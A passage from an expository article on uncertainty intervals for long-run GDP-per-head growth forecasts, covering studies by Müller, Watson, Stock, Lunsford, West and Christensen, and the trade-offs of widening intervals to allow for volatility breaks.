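| 25 years | 0.7% to 3.0% | −0.3% to 3.0% | −0.1% to 4.3% |
| 50 years | 0.8% to 2.8% | −0.6% to 2.9% | 0.4% to 3.6% |
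| 75 years | 0.9% to 2.7% | −0.9% to 3.2% | 0.7% to 3.3% |

Including the prewar years more than doubles the interval's width at ten years but adds only 44% at 75 years. The enlarged interval at 75 years is more than twice as wide as the Bayesian one because it allows for growth that stays slow for generations. For a planner with a very long horizon, the choice between prewar and postwar data therefore matters less than how persistent growth might be.

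The model behind these intervals does not include breaks in variance, but Müller and Watson simulated how such breaks would affect their coverage, using 65 years of data and a forecast horizon half as long. The Bayesian 90% intervals still covered 92% to 94% of outcomes, whether volatility shifted about once every ten years or about once every 65 years. However, the simulated shifts were smaller than the postwar fall, and they were as likely to be rises as falls, so their effects on average coverage partly cancelled out.

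Müller and Watson also worked through the case that the simulations left out. The standard deviation of annual growth per head was 7.8 percentage points in 1901–1946 and 2.4 in 1947–2014. A forecaster using the earlier data would have given a 67% interval of 0.1% to 3.7% for average growth over 1947–1992. Using postwar volatility would have narrowed the interval to 1.3% to 2.4%, less than a third as wide. Actual average growth was 2.1%, inside both intervals. Müller and Watson called the wide interval implausible in hindsight but thought it more reasonable for its time, since many forecasters in 1946 expected a return to the conditions of the 1930s. They concluded that a forecaster may sometimes need to model large volatility breaks explicitly, by specifying a random process for volatility and averaging over its possible paths.

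In *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Lunsford and West (2023) checked intervals of this kind against a much longer record. They used data from 23 mostly developed countries, starting in most cases in the 1870s, and made their first forecasts between 1918 and 1939. They found that for several models, 68% intervals for growth per head at horizons of up to 50 years had a median coverage across countries of roughly 68%, but coverage varied considerably between countries.

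That variation is unsurprising, because a century contains only two separate fifty-year periods. The 23 countries also went through the same depression and world war, so they provide much less evidence than 23 independent histories would. Lunsford and West's own long-run projection for GDP growth was 1.5% a year, with a 68% interval of 0.7% to 2.3%, according to NBER's *Evaluating Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*.

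Pooling data from many countries can also help to construct the interval. Müller, Stock and Watson (2019), in *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics*, modelled GDP per head in 113 countries from 1900 to 2017. In their model, each country's GDP per head depends on a global trend and on the country's position relative to that trend, which changes very slowly. Because countries share the global trend and some move together in groups, each country's history helps to forecast the others. The resulting intervals were narrower than those based on one country at a time, but the paths over 100 years remained very uncertain.

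Müller and colleagues filtered out movements shorter than about 15 years, including the business cycle, so most of the 1984 fall in volatility doesn't enter their model directly. The model does include longer prewar booms and collapses, as outcomes of the same process that will generate growth over the next century. However, only 36 to 52 of the countries have data for 1900–1949, so the postwar decades have much more influence overall.

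Experts can consider changes that do not appear in past data. Working with Kenneth Gillingham and William Nordhaus, Christensen (2015) combined the percentiles experts gave for average annual growth between 2010 and 2100. A normal distribution fitted to the answers had a mean of 2.3% and a standard deviation of about 1.15 points, which implies a 90% interval of 0.4% to 4.2%. Over ninety years, output would grow to 1.4 times its starting level at 0.4% a year and to about 40 times at 4.2%.

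The expert interval is about twice as wide as Müller and Watson's 75-year Bayesian interval for the United States based on postwar data, though the two do not measure exactly the same thing. It reflects breaks in variance and the prewar record only as far as each expert considered them, and nobody can check its coverage before 2100. One method of combining the experts' answers averaged their standard deviations, which leaves out their disagreement about the mean and so makes the interval somewhat too narrow.

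### Whether the extra width is worth it

Because breaks are rare, an interval that allows for one will be too wide in most years. In the example with a 10% chance that volatility doubles, the widened 90% interval covers 93% of outcomes if the calm regime lasts and 63% if volatility doubles. Its coverage is 90% only on average, weighting the two cases by their probabilities.

Averaging is appropriate here because the forecaster doesn't know whether the regime will last. Given that uncertainty, the outcome has a 90% chance of falling inside the widened interval. In the earlier example of calm and turbulent years, averaging was a fault because the forecaster ignored a difference between known states. Once a break is visible, the forecaster should stop averaging and use the new regime's volatility.

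The interval score adds an interval's width to a penalty for outcomes that fall outside it, so widening the interval increases the first part and reduces the expected penalty. The table compares the scores of the widened and unadjusted intervals, again with a 10% chance of doubling.

| Change in expected score (lower is better) | Calm regime lasts | Volatility doubles | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
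| 90% interval | +1% | −8% | −1% |
| 99% interval | +17% | −48% | −12% |

The adjustment hardly matters for a 90% interval, and a central bank forecasting the next year could reasonably leave it out. The case for adjusting is much stronger for 99% intervals and for long horizons. With the widths used here, the widened 99% interval has the better expected score if the chance that volatility doubles is above about 5%. A user whose losses grow faster than the size of the miss, such as a bank that could fail in a slump, would want the extra width even at a lower probability.

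The strongest objection to widening the interval is that nobody can verify the assumed probability of a break. Over forty calm quarters, the widened 90% interval should miss about three times and the unadjusted one four times, a difference far too small to detect. A forecaster could therefore defend almost any width by citing a break that might happen. If the forecaster also reported the interval that assumes no break, along with the assumed probability of a break and the volatility assumed to follow it, users could at least see how much of the width comes from past errors and how much from judgement.
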